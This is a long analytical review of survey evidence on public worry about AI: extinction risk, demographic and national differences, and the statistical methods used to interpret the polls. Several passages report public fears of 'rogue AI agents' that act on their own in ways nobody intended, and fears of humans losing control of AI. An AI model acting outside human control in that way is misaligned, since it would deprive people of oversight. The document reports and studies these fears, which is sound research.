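An estimated 9% of British adults would name AI. Climate change came first at 58%, and AI was about level with natural disasters (10%). Rethink Priorities compared its figures with a 2023 YouGov poll, in which Britons chose up to three causes from a list:

| Cause of extinction | Unprompted, Rethink Priorities, 2024 | Chosen from a list, YouGov, 2023 |
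|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI or robots | 9% | 17% |

Most of YouGov's respondents seem to have picked only two causes, while about 90% of Rethink Priorities' gave three. Rethink Priorities' shares, in the left-hand column, should therefore be higher, and for climate change, pandemics and asteroids they are. Nuclear war is an exception mainly because many people just wrote "war". In all, 75% named war or weapons of mass destruction of some kind. AI's share, however, was only about half as large without a list. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until they see it on a list, or that they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. Its data can't show which is right. The difference matters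 because only in the second case did people hold the belief before YouGov asked.

In Britain, fear of extinction is a poor guide to political priorities. Over half of the public named climate change as a likely cause of human extinction in 2024, yet in January 2026 only 7% mentioned pollution, the environment or climate change to Ipsos as an important issue facing the country. AI's low standing as a national issue therefore doesn't show that few people think it dangerous.

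The other main source is the Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise public awareness of such risks. Since December 2022 it has asked Americans to list, in order of probability, three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. Each survey has 300 participants, recruited through Prolific. The Observatory counts people as aware of the risk from AI if they mention AI, robots or computers, but not if they write "technology". The share counted as aware rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey.

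In a sample of 300, 24% is 72 people. If these were random samples, the margin of error for comparing two surveys would be about 6 points, so the rise from 12% to 15% could be chance, but the rise from 15% to 24% probably isn't. However, Prolific is an opt-in panel, and its users may well hear about AI sooner than other people. Rethink Priorities lists its weighting and larger sample among its improvements on the Observatory's early work. The surveys are better evidence of a trend than of the true percentage at any one time. The Observatory more or less agrees. It says that its method is rough, that some participants don't answer seriously, and that the 24% means little by itself.

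Pew's measure of general concern about AI among Americans has hardly moved since 2023, but over much the same period, the share naming AI as a cause of extinction doubled in the Observatory's surveys. Both can be true if people who were already worried have changed what they worry about.

Readers of the Observatory's results reasonably objected that someone may find it plausible that AI could end humanity and still think three other causes more likely. The Observatory replied that this would make little difference because few people have three other serious extinction worries. But nearly all the British respondents filled all three places, usually with climate change, war or disease. AI is counted only if it displaces one of those, so the method probably misses some people who fear it. It may also include some who don't fear it much, because people can put AI in their top three without thinking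 it likely to end humanity.

### What happens when the pollster names the danger

When pollsters mention the danger themselves, far more people say they are worried. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a national poll released on 30 September 2026, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That is about three times the Observatory's 24% and about seventy times the share who name technology as the country's main problem.

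The 73% combines 38% who were "very concerned" with 35% who were "somewhat concerned". The words "could potentially" also make it easy to express concern, since someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1% might reasonably be somewhat concerned, given what is at stake. Quinnipiac University ran the poll soon after public warnings about rogue AI agents, systems that act on their own in ways nobody intended, so the subject was fresh in people's minds.

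Answers are hard to interpret even when surveys ask for a probability instead of a feeling. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was around 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. The Observatory also asked for probabilities and found that many people would give a number, sometimes a high one, even if they didn't see AI as an extinction risk at all.

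Another Quinnipiac University question is more informative because it made people choose. Asked which concerned them more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity, 33% said autonomous AI agents harming humanity, and 2% volunteered that neither would happen. About a third of Americans therefore fear losing control of AI more than they fear human misuse of it, which is a large minority for a danger that many people would have known only from films a few years ago. Those who chose human misuse may also fear losing control.

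Other polls also place loss of control somewhat below more familiar worries, though not always. In the *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) by Morning Consult, an American market research firm, the leading concerns are misinformation, job losses and data privacy, and fewer people worry about threats to the economy as a whole or to human civilisation. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that Americans in the Public First poll increasingly worried about misinformation, AI's use of resources and its effect on jobs. Across all 15 countries, however, GZERO Media lists losing control of advanced AI among the most common fears, alongside job losses and misuse by bad actors. It reports that many respondents described AI that "takes control" as a major source of anxiety, but gives no figure, so this is evidence that the fear exists well beyond the United States but not of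 how common it is.

### Are these opinions people already held?

The 73% might include many non-attitudes, which are answers that people make up on the spot because they had no opinion before the interview. Someone who first hears the idea from an interviewer may well say "somewhat concerned" out of politeness. People who bring up AI themselves must already have connected it with extinction. If the Observatory's 24% were accurate for the whole country, roughly half of American adults would express the fear when asked but not raise it unprompted. Some of them have probably thought about it and put other dangers first, while others went along with the question, and these polls can't separate the two groups.

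I would put the share of Americans with a settled fear of extinction or loss of control between a quarter and two-fifths, based on the Observatory's 24%, the 33% who worry more about autonomous AI and the 38% who are very concerned about human survival. These figures come from different questions, so they agree only roughly.

Fear for jobs looks more like an established opinion. Only 14% of Americans told Pew Research Center in June 2026 that they weren't sure what AI would do to jobs, a low share for a 20-year forecast. People can also describe the harm in terms of their own lives. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver who pictures self-driving trucks running up and down his motorway day and night. Few people could describe as concretely how they might lose control of an advanced AI system.

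Yet the two fears get similar ratings when Americans are asked what their government should do. In the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. This is weak evidence that people worry equally about both, because respondents didn't have to choose between them and few people would oppose "human control." But it does mean that people who fear for their jobs and people who fear losing control of AI are not opposing groups.

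There is much less evidence from outside the United States. In the Netherlands, 11% of people named AI in answer to the Observatory's open question, about the same as the 9% Rethink Priorities found in Britain. Both figures are from 2024 or earlier, when the Observatory's American share was also much lower than it is now, and all three countries are rich. People in Nigeria or India, who expect more good from AI, might well fill the three places on the list with quite different dangers.

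## Who worries more within a country

In Greece, 59% of adults aged 50 and over told Pew Research Center in 2025 that they were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 18% of those under 35. That 41-point gap is wider than the one between Americans and South Koreans, who are at opposite ends of Pew's ranking of countries.

Age itself may not be the reason, though. Older Greeks are also much less likely than young Greeks to have heard a lot about AI (20% against 68%), and in most countries older people have had less schooling and spend less time online. Researchers usually use regression to find out which of these traits matters.

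### How a regression separates one trait from another

A regression is a formula that predicts an outcome from several traits at once. Each trait has a coefficient, a number that gives the change in the prediction when that trait changes and the others stay the same. Imagine a country with equal numbers of young and old adults, where 80% of the young but only 20% of the old are online almost constantly. The shares who worry about AI are:

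| | Online almost constantly | Online less often | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 20% | 50% | 26% |
| Old | 25% | 55% | 49% |

The old are 23 points more worried than the young. A regression on both traits gives the formula below, in which each trait counts as 1 if it applies to a person and 0 if it doesn't:

worry (%) = 20 + 5 × old + 30 × online less often

Among people with the same internet habits, older people are only 5 points more worried. The other 18 points of the gap exist because older people are more often in the group that is online less (60% of 30 is 18). For yes/no outcomes, researchers usually fit a logistic regression, which keeps every prediction between 0% and 100%, and then convert the results back into percentage points.

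Even the 5 points would not show that growing older makes people worry. Older people might differ from younger people in some unmeasured way, such as how much television news they watch. Adjustment can also hide a real effect. If people go online less because they are getting old, and worry more because they are online less, then those 18 points are an effect of age too. The formula fits equally well whether being offline makes people worry or worry keeps people offline.

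Pew's published comparisons between groups are raw gaps, like the 23 points in the example. Its 2025 survey of 25 countries has these for the share who are mainly concerned:

| Trait | More concerned group | Where the gap appears | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 50 and over | 19 countries | Brazil: 60%, against 32% of under-35s |
| Gender | Women | Some countries | United Kingdom: 47%, against 32% of men |
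| Education | Less educated | About half the countries | — |
| Internet use | Online less than almost constantly | Many countries | Greece: 52%, against 20% |

There is plenty of other research, but it is concentrated in a few countries. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that 28% covered the United States and only about a tenth compared several countries. The review also found almost no empirical work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. The findings below therefore concern who worries about AI in general, and the people who worry about advanced AI may be different.

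### Age, and the young Americans who caught up

In the 19 countries where Pew found a significant age gap, the median gap was 17 points, and the smallest was 7 points, in the United States. (Pew's text counts 18 countries, but its chart shows 19.) Pew found no significant gap in India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, South Korea or Turkey. In all of these except Nigeria, older people were less likely than younger people to say how much they had heard about AI, so some older people may have had no opinion to report.

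Ipsos asks about nervousness and excitement separately, and found that people under 35 were both the most nervous and the most excited. This can be consistent with Pew's results, because young people who feel both strongly are in Pew's middle group, while a 70-year-old who is mildly nervous and not at all excited counts as mainly concerned. Pew's age gap may reflect older people's lack of excitement as much as their worry.

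In the United States even the gap in Pew's own data has nearly closed. These are the shares of Americans who were more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 56% | 59% |

American concern about AI has plateaued since 2023 because a 13-point rise among adults under 30 has offset a 12-point fall among those aged 50 to 64. The oldest group was 19 points more concerned than the youngest in 2023, but only 4 points more concerned in 2026. Age alone therefore does not explain why older Americans were more worried in 2023.

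### Gender, education and income

Gender gaps appear in some countries but not others. The best evidence on this comes from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey of beliefs and values. Its latest wave asks whether AI is good or bad for humanity, which measures how people judge AI's effects, not how concerned they are. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed 40,960 answers from 24 countries. Among people who gave a view, 57% said AI was good for humanity.

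Researchers trained ten prediction models for each country, each on a different random part of the sample, and recorded which survey questions helped most. Gender ranked among the ten most useful questions in at least half the models for only five countries, and year of birth for only four. The models also used hundreds of other answers, so they could be picking up gender and age indirectly, through related beliefs and habits.

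In about half of the countries Pew surveyed, people with less education are more likely to be mainly concerned about AI. Flanders and Nungsari also found that university-educated people tended to view AI more favourably. Pew divides "less" from "more" education at the end of lower secondary school in middle-income countries and at the end of upper secondary school in high-income ones, so the same label covers quite different people in Kenya and in Japan. The pattern also seems to reverse when people are asked for forecasts rather than feelings, since better-educated people in many middle-income countries are more pessimistic about jobs.

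The effect of income is harder to isolate because income and education are closely linked. Flanders and Nungsari combined education, income, occupation and place of residence into one measure of advantage, and sorted respondents into eleven types by their values (described below). Within at least four of these types, more advantaged people viewed AI more favourably, but the measure can't separate the effect of education from that of income. A European Commission survey mentioned in The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026) found that fear of displacement was highest among younger, poorer and less educated workers.

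### How much people know about AI

In many of the countries Pew surveyed, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited about it. In South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. The gap between the public and specialists is wider. In a 2024 Pew survey, 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of AI experts (The Next Web, 2026).

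This evidence doesn't show that telling people more about AI would calm them, because people who like a technology read about it, and a few make a career of it. Experts may also be reluctant to think badly of their own work. Only an experiment that gives information to randomly chosen people can show whether the information itself reduces worry, and a later section covers several.

### Fear for one's own job

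Pew's American data by age don't fit well with the idea that people whose jobs are at risk worry most about AI. Adults aged 65 and over, most of whom have retired, are the most concerned group (59%) and the least likely to expect AI to cut jobs (63%). Those aged 50 to 64, many of whom would struggle to change occupations, are the least concerned (47%), though 72% expect job cuts.

These are averages for whole age groups, so within each group, the people who fear for their jobs could still be the ones who worry about AI. The idea that job fears drive concern fits young people better, since their concern and job pessimism have both risen. Testing it properly would require asking the same people about their own jobs and their general concern, then adjusting for age.

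*Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, gives another reason not to explain concern by jobs alone. It reports a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. The 6,000 participants, in the United States and Canada, judged scenarios in which generative AI or moving work abroad changed both employment and prices. In every scenario, they responded at least as strongly to the change in prices as to the change in jobs.

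People evidently judge AI as shoppers as well as workers. But choosing between hypothetical scenarios doesn't directly measure worry, and someone who would accept some job losses for cheaper goods in a survey may feel differently when jobs are cut in their own office.

### Political leaning

In the United States, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to be mainly concerned about AI in June 2025, at 50% and 51%. Until then, Republicans had been the more concerned party in every year since 2021, according to prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a repost of a Pew analysis. In an April 2026 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, Democrats (61% unfavourable towards AI) and independents (64%) were among the main sources of pessimism.

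Some of the change between those polls is due to differences between their questions, but Pew's own series also shows the gap closing. Magistro and colleagues found that Democrats were especially likely to prefer AI to offshoring, though people who dislike AI may still prefer it if they dislike offshoring more.

One possible reason for the shift is that people's views of AI follow their views of whoever is in power. In most of the countries Pew surveyed, supporters of the governing party had more trust in their country to regulate AI. The United States fit that pattern under a Republican president, with 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusting the country to regulate AI. Whatever the cause, political leaning can stop predicting concern within a year or two, so worry about AI shouldn't be called a conservative or a liberal trait. There is less evidence from outside the United States.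 Pew's 2025 report breaks concern down by age, gender, education, internet use and awareness, but not by ideology.

### Trust in institutions and faith in science

In 19 of Pew's 25 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely than those who were mainly concerned to trust their own country to regulate it. The gap ranged from 12 points in Indonesia to 35 in Greece, where 51% of the excited group and 16% of the concerned group trusted their country to do so. Since both questions are about AI, people who dislike the technology may answer both negatively, largely regardless of how they view their government.

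General trust is a cleaner test, but the results are mixed. Flanders and Nungsari found that people with more confidence in other people and in social media tended to view AI favourably. With other factors controlled for, however, people with more confidence in the government than their compatriots viewed AI slightly less favourably. Flanders and Nungsari suggest that some people may welcome AI because they believe capable institutions will keep it in check, and others because they distrust officials and hope a machine will be fairer. If both groups exist, their effects would partly cancel out in an average. The survey can't confirm this because it had no question about whether respondents wanted AI to replace an institution.

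The strongest predictor, by a clear margin, was a question about whether science and technology make the world better or worse. It was among the ten most useful questions in at least one model for each of the 24 countries, and in at least half the models for 20 of them.

The full model, which uses 287 questions, can distinguish a randomly chosen person who thinks AI is good for humanity from one who thinks it is bad 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Without the science question, it is right 75% of the time. Age, schooling, religion, politics and values therefore leave much of what people think about AI unexplained. An earlier study of 20 economies by Rice and Wu, summarised by Flanders and Nungsari, also found that most individual effects were small.

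I think the science question gives at most a partial answer. Flanders and Nungsari reasonably distinguish general optimism about technology from views of AI, since a person can admire vaccines and fear chatbots. But much of the correlation shows only that people who like technology in general also like AI, which doesn't explain why some people like technology.

Predictors drawn from some countries also work poorly in others. When the researchers trained a model on 23 countries and applied it to the remaining one, its success rate fell to 65% on average. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco it was below 55%, hardly better than chance.

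### Sorting people into types

A regression estimates how each trait shifts the average answer to one question. It does not show how a person's answers to different questions are related, such as whether people who fear for their privacy also fear for their jobs. To study that, researchers increasingly sort people into types.

A common method, latent class analysis, assumes that the population consists of a few hidden types and that each type has its own probability of giving each answer. Suppose 30% of people are alarmed and call any given risk serious with a probability of 0.9, while the other 70% are calm and do so with a probability of 0.2. The share who call two particular risks serious is

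0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.2² ≈ 0.27.

Overall, 41% of people call each of the two risks serious. If the two answers were unrelated, only about 17% (0.41²) would call both serious. The actual share is higher, and the method uses gaps like this to estimate how many types of people there are, how large each type is, and how likely each type is to call each risk serious.

Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, sorted 5,255 members of Pew's American panel into four types based on their answers to nine questions about AI risks. They named the types Concerned Pragmatists (43%), Extreme Alarm (29%), Moderate Skeptics (18%) and AI Ambivalent (11%). The more concerned a type was about AI, the more serious its members considered local road hazards such as speeding and drunk driving.

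Speeding has little to do with AI, so some concern about AI probably reflects a general tendency to see the world as dangerous. Rafe and colleagues favour a version of this explanation in which people's worldviews shape how they respond to many hazards. Another possibility is that some respondents pick the strongest option on every question, and the method would also group them as a type.

Flanders and Nungsari sorted people into eleven types using 243 questions about religion, family, politics, money and other topics besides AI, then compared the types' views of AI. They left AI out of the sorting because types built from answers about AI are bound to differ in their views of it. The share who thought AI good for humanity ranged from 49% to 62% across the types. The most favourable type was secular and individualistic, but three religious types were within two points of it, and the least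 favourable type was also religious.

Differences between the types explained just 0.7% of the variation in people's answers. A type's average was typically about 4 points from the overall average, and each type contained large numbers of people on both sides. The sorting is somewhat unstable, since other reasonable settings put many people in different types, but the types still explained only about 1% of the variation or less. Supporters and opponents of AI don't yet seem to form camps with their own worldviews.

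### Does using AI reduce worry?

Frequent AI users tend to be less worried about it. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that in Gallup's 2026 survey for Microsoft, frequent users generally trusted the accuracy of AI's results more and felt more positive about it. Still, 68% of Americans who use AI every day are worried, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026). Many of them may also be hopeful, since Gallup asks about each feeling separately.

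Gallup's senior scientist, Pablo Diego-Rosell, told Gault that the relation between use, trust and lower worry was very strong but that its direction was unknown. Experience may reassure people as they find uses for a chatbot, catch some of its mistakes and perhaps stop thinking of it as mysterious. Or people who were already comfortable with AI may have taken it up while the worried stayed away. Optimism about science, which many people must have had before chatbots existed, could easily lead someone both to try AI and to think well of it.

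Using AI could even make some people more worried, such as a translator who sees a chatbot produce a good translation in seconds. Gallup's daily users also include people who use AI daily for their jobs, some of whom were probably told to use it and would rather not.

Trends over time are a weak test of whether using chatbots makes people worry less. Google reported that chatbot use in the United States rose from 29% to 40% of the public in a year, and Pew's figures for concern in 2024 and 2025 were almost identical. Even if use made people 20 points less likely to worry, an 11-point rise in use would lower national concern by only about 2 points. A survey could easily miss a change that small, and a few bad news stories could easily offset it.

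Young Americans fit less well with the idea that using AI reassures people. Most of them use chatbots, yet their concern rose 16 points between 2024 and 2026, and they are as likely to tell Pew that chatbots hurt their creativity as to say that chatbots help it. If using chatbots does reassure them, something else has outweighed that effect.

Interviewing the same people at least twice would give better evidence. Researchers could then fit two regressions:

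later worry = *a* + *b* × earlier use + *c* × earlier worry

later use = *d* + *e* × earlier worry + *f* × earlier use

A negative *b* would mean that, among people who were equally worried at the start, those who used AI more went on to worry less. A negative *e* would mean that worry kept people from using it. Both could be true. A stable trait such as optimism about science could still distort the results, so it helps to interview each person at least three times and compare them only with themselves.

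Repeated surveys don't necessarily show whether people have changed their minds. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports results from an American probability panel in February–March and again in June–July, broken down by how much people use AI. If frequent users were more worried in the summer, they might have changed their minds, or worried people might have become frequent users. Telling these explanations apart would require following the same individuals over time.

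An experiment would be even more convincing. Researchers could offer free access to AI tools and a short course to a random half of a sample, then measure everyone's worry a few months later. Suppose 60% of those with the offer became regular users, against 40% of the rest, and 47% of those with the offer were worried, against 50% of the rest. The offer would have raised regular use by 20 points and lowered worry by 3 points, so use lowered worry by 3 / 0.20 = 15 points among people who became regular users because of the offer. This assumes that the offer affected worry only through use, and not, for example, by making people grateful to the researchers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, the researchers would need about 4,400 people in each half of the sample, several times as many as most pollsters interview in a country.

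## Why some countries worry more than others

Most of the variation in worry about AI is between people in the same country, so rankings of countries make national differences look larger than they are. The best estimate of how much comes from *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026), which analysed the answers of about 42,000 adults in 29 countries to the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP).

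### How much there is to explain

The ISSP asked people how worried they were that machines, computer programs and AI would take over many human jobs in the next ten years. In the average country, about 60% were very or somewhat worried. The share was about 43% in Finland, 68% in the United States and 82% in the Philippines. Many countries were close to the average, and Bautista and colleagues warn against ranking them on small differences.

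Only 5% to 7% of the variation in answers lies between countries, despite the 39-point range. This estimate covers the jobs question and two others, on riding in a driverless car and having a robot perform an operation. Statisticians call this share the intraclass correlation. It would be 0% if every country had the same mix of opinions, and 100% if everyone within each country agreed but countries differed.

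For a yes/no outcome such as worried or not worried, researchers usually calculate it from a logistic model. The model assumes that each person has a hidden level of worry, and that anyone above a certain level answers "worried". The shape of the logistic curve fixes the variance among people in the same country at π²/3, or about 3.29. Researchers therefore only have to estimate σ², the variance between country averages:

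intraclass correlation = σ² / (σ² + 3.29)

If 6% of the variation in worry is between countries, the variance between countries (σ²) is about 0.21 and the standard deviation is 0.46 in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share who are worried divided by the share who are not. If 60% of people are worried in the average country, its log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. One standard deviation lower is −0.05, or 49% worried, and one standard deviation higher is 0.86, or 70%. About two-thirds of countries should fall between 49% and 70%. In a group of 29, the most and least worried countries are usually about two standard deviations from the average, so Finland and the Philippines are about as far apart as a 6% share implies.

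Differences between countries can therefore matter even when the intraclass correlation is small. A typical country is about 10 points from the average. Flanders and Nungsari grouped people into eleven types by their values, and a typical type was about 4 points from the average, though on a different question.

Traits such as age and education explain only a little of the remaining 93% or more. Some of the rest is noise. People who have never thought about AI and jobs may answer almost at random, which adds variation within every country and blurs the differences between them. If one person in five answered by tossing a coin, a country where 48% of the other respondents were worried would appear to have 49%, and one where 75% were worried would appear to have 70%. Without the random answers, the intraclass correlation would be about 10% instead of 6%.

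Other flaws may exaggerate the differences between countries. ISSP members did their interviews between late 2022 and early 2026, and worry jumped in 2023, so some gaps between countries may reflect when the interviews took place. People in some countries may also favour the strong end of any answer scale, which a later section covers. The study also provides little evidence about how rich and poor countries differ, because 26 of its 29 countries are high-income.

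The differences between countries are also hard to explain because the ISSP, despite its 42,000 respondents, covers only 29 countries, and many of the possible causes occur together. Rich countries tend to have more office jobs, older populations and more news about AI, and no analysis of 29 countries can separate all of these cleanly.

### National income

Income is the obvious place to start, because Pew found that concern is more widespread in high-income countries. The finding is based on interviews with more than 50,000 people, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026).

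The University of Melbourne and KPMG found a similar divide among 48,340 people in 47 countries. According to Melbourne Business School, 39% of people in advanced economies trust AI systems, compared with 57% in emerging ones. Worry is the dominant emotion in many advanced economies, and optimism in emerging ones. Across all the countries, 68% of people were optimistic and 61% were worried, so at least 29% were both.

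The survey was online, which distorts its samples most in poorer countries. Stanford HAI notes that the Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general. The Melbourne researchers found that the differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education. But those controls don't correct for panel members being keener on technology than other people of the same age and education, which is probably a bigger problem in Nigeria, where fewer people are online.

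The survey's results give some reason to suspect that its samples in poorer countries included unusually many AI enthusiasts. More than 80% of employees surveyed in India and Nigeria said they regularly used AI at work, far more than in most of Europe. Stanford HAI contrasts this with data on whole populations, in which AI adoption rises strongly with national income. Both patterns could be real, since many people in poorer countries are not employees, but a sample with too many enthusiasts would produce the same contrast.

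Evidence from other surveys is mixed. The most worried country in the ISSP, the Philippines, is middle-income, and one of the least worried, Finland, is rich. For *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues asked 500 people in each country how afraid they were of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China. National income did not correlate significantly with fear of AI in any of the six jobs.

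Worry can also change too quickly for changes in income to explain it. In the Ipsos AI Monitor, the share of Indians who said AI products make them nervous rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the largest rise in any country surveyed. Even where worry and income do go together, it is unclear why people in rich countries worry more. One possibility is that they use AI more.

### Gallup's "worried West" and the ecological fallacy

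In Gallup's survey for Microsoft, frequent AI users generally worry less than other people in the same country. But Gault reports that wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more worried, a pattern Gallup named the "Paradox of the Worried West". The Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta all rank near the top for worry.

Concluding from the country figures that using AI makes people worry would be an example of the ecological fallacy, which means inferring a relation between individuals from a relation between group averages. Suppose that there are two countries with these figures:

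| | Rich country | Poorer country |
|---|---|---|
| Share who use AI daily | 40% | 10% |
| Daily users who are worried | 55% | 30% |
| Other people who are worried | 75% | 50% |
| Everyone who is worried | 67% | 48% |

The share of people who use AI daily is four times as high in the rich country as in the other, and worry is 19 points higher. Yet in both countries, daily users are 20 points less likely to worry than other people. If only 10% of people in the rich country used AI daily, as in the other country, and each group there worried as much as before, 73% of its people would be worried instead of 67%. The gap between the countries would then be 25 points, so greater use narrows it. Something else makes both daily users and other people in the rich country more worried.

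Gallup's real figures are consistent with this. According to Begeek, 74% of Americans are worried, as are 68% of Americans who use AI daily. In Canada, 64% of those who have heard of AI are worried. So even if every American used AI daily and worried no more than today's daily users do, Americans would still be more worried than Canadians.

The same reversal appears with internet use. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that people who go online less often are more likely to be mainly concerned about AI, but concern is generally higher in countries where most people are online.

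Gallup's paradox, in which heavy AI use goes with worry, is limited to the West. Singapore has the largest share of daily users in the survey (46%), and more than 80% of Singaporeans who have heard of AI think it will improve their daily lives. In China, 35% use AI daily, compared with 29% in Canada, and most people expect it to benefit the country. Gault reports that positive feelings generally rose with adoption across the 37 countries, though the United States was an exception. Whatever raises worry in Canada seems to be absent or weaker in Singapore.

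Gallup asks people how they feel about AI only if they have heard of it, which may explain part of the paradox. In a country where few people have, those who answer are likely to be better educated and better connected, and such people tend to be more positive. In Canada, nearly everyone answers. Two countries with the same share of daily users may also have different mixes of light and heavy users. In Gallup's test interviews, people who used AI once a day felt very differently about it from people who used it many times a day.

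Negative feelings about AI outweigh positive ones in three countries, the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Another possible explanation, which Diego-Rosell of Gallup suggested to Gault, is that where worry and stress are already high, some of that mood may carry over to AI, though he added that the data can't show how much. Gallup could test this because its World Poll has for years asked people whether they felt worried or stressed the day before. If general worry accounts for much of the difference, countries that worry a lot about AI should also worry a lot about other things. This explanation seems to fit Palestine, where there is a war, better than the Netherlands.

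### Economic outlook and the kinds of jobs people do

People whose living standards have risen for decades may expect a new technology to raise them further, while people with stagnant wages may expect it to benefit someone else. Asian countries seem to fit this explanation. In Ipsos' 2025 survey, people in China, Indonesia, Thailand and Singapore were more hopeful than people in North America and Europe about what AI would do for the job market and for their own jobs. Greece, which had a long debt crisis, is among the more worried countries in both the ISSP and Pew's surveys.

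Japan is the main problem for this explanation. Its economy has grown slowly since the 1990s, but Japanese respondents were among the least afraid in Dong and colleagues' survey and among the most comfortable with driverless cars and robot surgeons in the ISSP. The Ipsos figures are also weak evidence, because they show that people who are hopeful about AI in general are hopeful about its effect on jobs, but don't show that a good economy made them hopeful. A better test would compare worry about AI with people's views of their national economy, which Pew often asks about.

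People may also worry more where AI threatens a larger share of jobs. Chatbots are better at office work than at farming or construction, and rich countries have more office workers.

If job structure were the main cause, however, workers in the most worried countries should also be the most afraid for their own jobs. In August 2025 the British polling company YouGov surveyed nine Western countries and found that only 16% to 27% of workers in each country were worried about AI's effect on their current job. The countries with the most negative views of AI were spread throughout that range. Workers may be misjudging the threat to their own jobs, but then job structure can explain national worry only if people notice the threat to other people's jobs.

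In the Philippines, 82% of people are worried about jobs. Filipinos were also more uncomfortable with driverless cars and robotic surgery than people in any of the other 28 countries. The country's large call-centre industry, which chatbots threaten, could explain the worry about jobs but not the discomfort with cars and surgery. It seems more likely that something broader affects all three answers, such as a general wariness of machines or a habit of giving strong answers.

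Polls also give conflicting results on which countries expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 survey in which more than 60% of South Koreans expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. A year later, 76% of South Koreans told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs. Opinion could not plausibly have changed that much, so most of the difference must come from the questions or the samples. South Korea's mix of jobs could explain one of these results, but not both.

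### Trust in government

People may worry less about a powerful technology if they think their government can control it. Stanford HAI reports that 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in the Ipsos survey. The average was 54%. Trust was highest in Southeast Asia, at 81% in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia. These countries are also among the most optimistic about AI.

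As with Pew's data on trust within countries, though, both answers may only reflect how much people like AI. Measures that don't mention AI support the explanation less well. Dong and colleagues found no significant correlation between fear of AI and the strength of the rule of law, which should be greater where institutions deserve trust. Flanders and Nungsari found that individuals with more confidence in government viewed AI slightly less favourably, which also fits the explanation poorly.

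That last result doesn't rule out an effect of trust at the national level. Living in a country with capable regulators could reassure everyone there, including people who dislike the government. Inferring otherwise from differences between individuals would be the ecological fallacy in reverse. To test this, researchers would need to follow several countries over time and see whether worry fell after a government became more trusted or passed a law on AI.

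### News coverage and the English-speaking countries

Gault points out that Americans have been hearing for months from AI company insiders that the technology could end all life on Earth. *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace*, the Max Planck Society's summary of research by Dong and colleagues, also names media narratives as an influence on fear, along with national AI policies and experience of earlier technologies. Dong and colleagues did not measure any of these influences.

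How much people have heard about AI doesn't match how worried they are. In Pew's 2026 survey, according to АПН, more than half of people in Japan and Singapore had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 48% in the United States and 47% in Canada. If news coverage explains why some countries worry more, the reason must be the content of the stories. To test that, researchers could classify stories in each country as alarming or hopeful and check whether worry rises after a run of alarming ones.

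English-speaking countries share films, newspapers and technology companies, so if coverage matters they ought to have similar opinions. YouGov found that they do. In its nine-country poll, Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States were consistently more negative about AI than the five Western European countries:

| | Australia, Britain, Canada, US | Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Spain |
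|---|---|---|
| Drawbacks of AI will outweigh benefits | 31–36% | 14–27% |
| Worried about AI's effect on their future career | 33–36% | 21–28% |
| Same, aged 18–29 | 40–49% | 23–38% |

On all three questions, every English-speaking country was more negative than every Western European one. Spain was the most positive country, with 49% expecting more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 25% to 28% in the four English-speaking countries. YouGov also asked whether AI's effect so far had been good or bad in 17 areas of life. On job security, Britons who said bad outnumbered those who said good by 56 percentage points, whereas slightly more Italians and Spaniards said good than bad.

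The pattern is less consistent in other polls. When YouGov asked people in 17 markets how they felt about AI's growing role in everyday life, the French were the most likely to say "concerned" (27%), just ahead of Americans (26%) and Britons (25%). In Pew's 2025 survey, Italians were as likely as Americans to be mainly concerned, although Italy was one of the more positive countries in YouGov's poll.

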